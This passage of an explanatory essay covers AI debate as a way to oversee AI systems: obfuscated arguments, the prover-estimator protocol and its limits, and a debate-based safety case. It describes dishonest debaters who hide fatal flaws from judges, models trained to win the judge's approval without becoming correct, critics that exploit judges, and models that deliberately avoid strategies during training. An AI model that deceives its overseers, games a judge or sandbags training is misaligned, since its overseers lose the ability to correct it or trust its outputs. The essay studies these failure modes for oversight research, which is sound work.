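Michael and colleagues raise this objection themselves. They suggest pushing dishonest debaters much harder to win, which may be practical only with AI systems that debate well. The language models in later experiments were mostly too weak, or too reluctant to lie, for that. Michael and colleagues also warn against using only debaters trained to be helpful and honest, because a powerful form of deception might then first appear in later, more capable systems, before honest debaters had learned to counter it.

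### Arguments whose flaw nobody can locate

Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano found a dishonest strategy that can work even when both debaters know the answer is wrong. They had people debate counterintuitive physics questions, largely from the book *Thinking Physics*, under rules that broke each argument into smaller and smaller claims. In *Debate update* (2020), they call the strategy an obfuscated argument, meaning a long argument containing a few fatal mistakes that neither debater can locate.

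Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps and fails if any step is wrong. If exactly one is wrong, a judge who checks 20 steps at random has a 2% chance of finding it. The honest debater can say only that there must be a mistake somewhere, and a dishonest debater can say the same about a sound argument. In both cases the judge hears the same dispute and finds that almost every step they check is correct.

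Barnes and Christiano's simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of primes. The honest debater shows that the number is not prime with a standard test and a proof that the test works. The dishonest debater splits the range of possible factors at a suitable number X, then claims that there is no prime factor below X and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one claim is false, but would have to factor the number to know which. Barnes and Christiano do not think this example would fool a judge, because the two arguments look so different. In the physics debates, though, they could not find a reliable way to tell such arguments apart.

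They also describe a strategy for the dishonest debater, who chooses a supporting claim that would probably be true if the answer were right and has about a 50% chance of being true if it is wrong. The debater asserts that claim and repeats the process. If the answer is wrong, five independent claims of this kind have only a 3% chance (0.5⁵) of all being true. At least one is then probably false, but the debater doesn't know which, so questioning the debater will not reveal it.

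The 2018 theory avoided this problem by assuming debaters have unlimited computing power. In the prime-counting example, Bob can always pick the half with the wrong total because he can count the primes himself. Barnes and Christiano concluded that with realistic debaters, judges can trust an argument only if it is short enough to check or robust enough to survive many mistakes. If an argument of 1,000 steps failed only when at least 100 of them were wrong, 20 random checks would catch a failed argument about 88% of the time.

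Michael and colleagues did not find obfuscated arguments to be a significant problem. They note that their debates were free conversations with quotes and a questioning judge, whereas the physics experiments used branching arguments and a few tricky questions chosen to explore the limits of debate. The stories were also short enough for a debater to check a doubtful claim in minutes, so a dishonest debater could not hide a mistake from an opponent. Their result is therefore weak evidence about whether obfuscated arguments would be a problem on questions where mistakes are hard to find.

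Brown-Cohen and Irving's *Prover-Estimator Debate* offers a possible solution to the problem. In the discussion under a 2025 post about it, Geoffrey Irving said that the experiments since 2018 had been too underpowered in various ways to detect the problem. Barnes wanted experimenters to ask whether judges reach the right answer with very high reliability, instead of whether they beat a baseline by a statistically significant margin. The NYU judges' 84% accuracy would probably not meet that standard.

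### Prover–estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, propose rules that do not require the honest side to locate the flaw. One debater, Alice, is the prover, and the other, Bob, is the estimator. The debate repeats the following steps:

1. Alice breaks a claim into subclaims.
2. Bob states how likely each subclaim is to be true.
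3. Alice picks one subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right.
4. Alice breaks that subclaim down in turn, until what remains is simple enough for the judge to check.

In round *k*, the judge decides whether Bob's probabilities for the new subclaims are consistent with the one he gave for the claim above them. Alice gains *r*^*k* points if they are inconsistent in the direction she predicted and loses the same amount if they are not. She scores zero if she said Bob was right. In the last round, the judge compares Bob's probability with the truth of the claim. Bob's score is the negative of Alice's. Because *r* is greater than 2, each round can outweigh all the earlier ones together. With *r* = 3, the first three rounds are worth at most 3 + 9 + 27 = 39 points and the fourth is worth 81.

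Suppose Alice is honest and Bob denies a true claim. His probabilities must return to the truth in some later round, or the judge's final check will contradict him. Alice wins more in that round than she lost in the earlier ones. Now suppose Alice is lying with an obfuscated argument, and neither of them knows where the mistake is. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can find probabilities that Alice cannot tell from the truth, using not much more computing power than she does. Her predictions about his errors are then no better than chance, and her average score is close to zero. Since honesty earns her more, she should prefer it.

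They compare this to code review. A reviewer who suspects a tangled program has bugs may be unable to point to one, but can still rate the program as unreliable until its author supplies convincing tests.

The proof that an honest Alice wins requires her argument to be stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims do not change the conclusion. Suppose a conclusion holds only if 20 independent steps are all true. If each step is 99% likely, the conclusion is 82% likely, but if each is 95% likely, it is only 36% likely. Bob could therefore defeat a true claim by lowering every estimate by 4 points, and Alice would struggle to show that any one estimate was wrong. If the conclusion instead needs only most of 20 independent pieces of evidence to hold up, it is more than 99% likely in both cases. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that enough independent evidence makes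 an argument stable. If no stable argument exists, the protocol rejects the claim even if it is true.

Barnes praised the mathematics but replied that the protocol does not solve the original physics examples. As she understands the stability condition, it rules out any proof that needs every step to be correct. The difficulty had always been telling sound long arguments from obfuscated ones, and judges could already avoid deception by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. This is a strong objection to the claim that the protocol avoids the problem. The protocol gives a reason to expect that obfuscation would not help a debater win, but it also excludes honest arguments of the kind that caused the problem.

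The first version of the paper had an error in its main theorem, caused by the definition of stability. Three new authors found and corrected it, and the revised version appeared in July 2026. Irving added that the guarantee holds only if Bob knows what Alice knows, as two copies of one model would. Another reader asked what happens if people systematically misjudge the simple claims, for example by finding gloomy ones improbable. Irving agreed that this could defeat the method regardless of the debate rules. One concern was that organisations plan to use such methods to check safety research done by AI, and "people love to be optimistic that new safety schemes might work."

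Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried the protocol on questions from QuALITY. They trained one copy of a one-billion-parameter model as prover and another as estimator, and used stronger models to check the final claims. The training did not produce truthful reasoning, and the models settled into strategies that exploited the estimator or conveyed nothing useful. Guan and Hou argue that the small scale does not fully explain the failure, but that is hard to establish with a model this small, which sometimes failed to state a valid probability.

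### From good verdicts to an honest model

In a 2024 talk, Michael said the experiments show supervisors becoming more accurate, whereas the goal is to train models to be more accurate. An average accuracy of 84% can hide the cases that matter most in training. If lies won 90% of the time on one-eighth of questions and about 5% of the time on the rest, judges would still be right 84% of the time overall, but a model trained on their verdicts would learn to lie on that eighth.

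Training can also make verdicts less accurate, because the model learns to produce whatever the judge approves. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), a small model was trained on school mathematics problems with itself as the judge. The share of answers the judge approved rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* is the best evidence that a critic can slow this, though the critics also exploited the judge until the researchers limited the length of the critiques.

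Lechner and colleagues give a theoretical reason for caution. Earlier work mostly asked whether an honest debater has a winning strategy, but training may not find that strategy even if it exists. Lechner and colleagues construct cases in which two opposing debaters cannot learn the right answers, while two cooperating debaters can learn them after a constant number of mistakes. In other cases, a learner that would make *d* mistakes under a perfect judge makes a number proportional to *d* × *k* when the judge errs in *k* rounds. These are worst cases in a simplified model, so they do not predict the results of ordinary training, but they show that learning can be much less accurate than judging.

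The NYU task also avoided some difficulties that would arise in training. One of the two answers was always marked correct, but a model that proposes its own answers may produce two wrong ones. Michael said researchers had hardly explored how to choose between two wrong answers so as to push the model in the right direction. Judges at NYU could also resolve an ambiguous question by asking what its writer had meant. A deployed system would have to learn what the user meant, and Michael and colleagues worry that a debater could talk the user into a framing that leads to a harmful answer.

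People are too slow to judge every training debate, so Michael and colleagues propose training an AI judge on human verdicts and continuing to check it against people as the debaters improve. Their experiments tested human judges, so the results don't show how well a model imitating those judges would judge unfamiliar debates.

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) sets out what a developer would need in order to argue that a system trained through debate is safe. The developer needs an exploration guarantee, which is evidence that the model is not passing up substantial reward, because a model that deliberately avoided some strategies in training could keep bad behavior that training never corrected. The developer also needs a protocol without obfuscated arguments, good human input, and continued training while the system is in use. Even then, the case covers only low-stakes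 uses. The NYU experiments bear mainly on the quality of the human input.

### The courtroom comparison and the case for optimism

Michael and colleagues compare debate to trials in common-law countries such as the United States and the United Kingdom, where each side's lawyer argues as strongly as the rules allow. In theory, two committed advocates will bring out the best evidence for each side. A single investigator who neglects one side may miss something important. Consultancy judges often went wrong in this way.

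Critics of adversarial trials point out that the more skilful lawyer has an advantage, that prosecutors often have more resources than defence lawyers, and that lawyers can surprise each other with evidence they kept secret before the trial. Trials can also be so long and expensive that defendants accept plea bargains against their interests. Some legal systems avoid these problems by having a neutral magistrate run the investigation. Michael and colleagues reply that a neutral AI magistrate would need an incentive to seek the truth, and creating that incentive is the problem debate is meant to solve.

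Michael and colleagues also think AI debate could avoid some of the courtroom's faults. Two copies of the same model would have equal skill and could see the same evidence, and long debates would cost far less than long trials. These are real advantages, but equal skill does not make two answers equally easy to defend. If the false answer has a simple explanation and the true answer needs a complicated one, two identical debaters may still mislead the judge. Michael and colleagues accept that nobody knows when weighing two opposing accounts leads to the truth.

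The researchers remain optimistic about debate because checking claims against evidence, and rejecting those that fail, should in principle help people find the truth. Even if debate is not a full solution, it could make supervisors more attentive and efficient where they lack expertise.

They also propose a fallback for debates that are too confusing to settle. Judges could side with a debater only when that debater has positively proved their case, and otherwise stay undecided. This would make debate less powerful, because the original proposal lets a judge accept a claim when the opponent cannot refute it. Judges could still reach some useful verdicts if they knew when they were unsure, but the NYU judges were overconfident about the verdicts they felt surest of.
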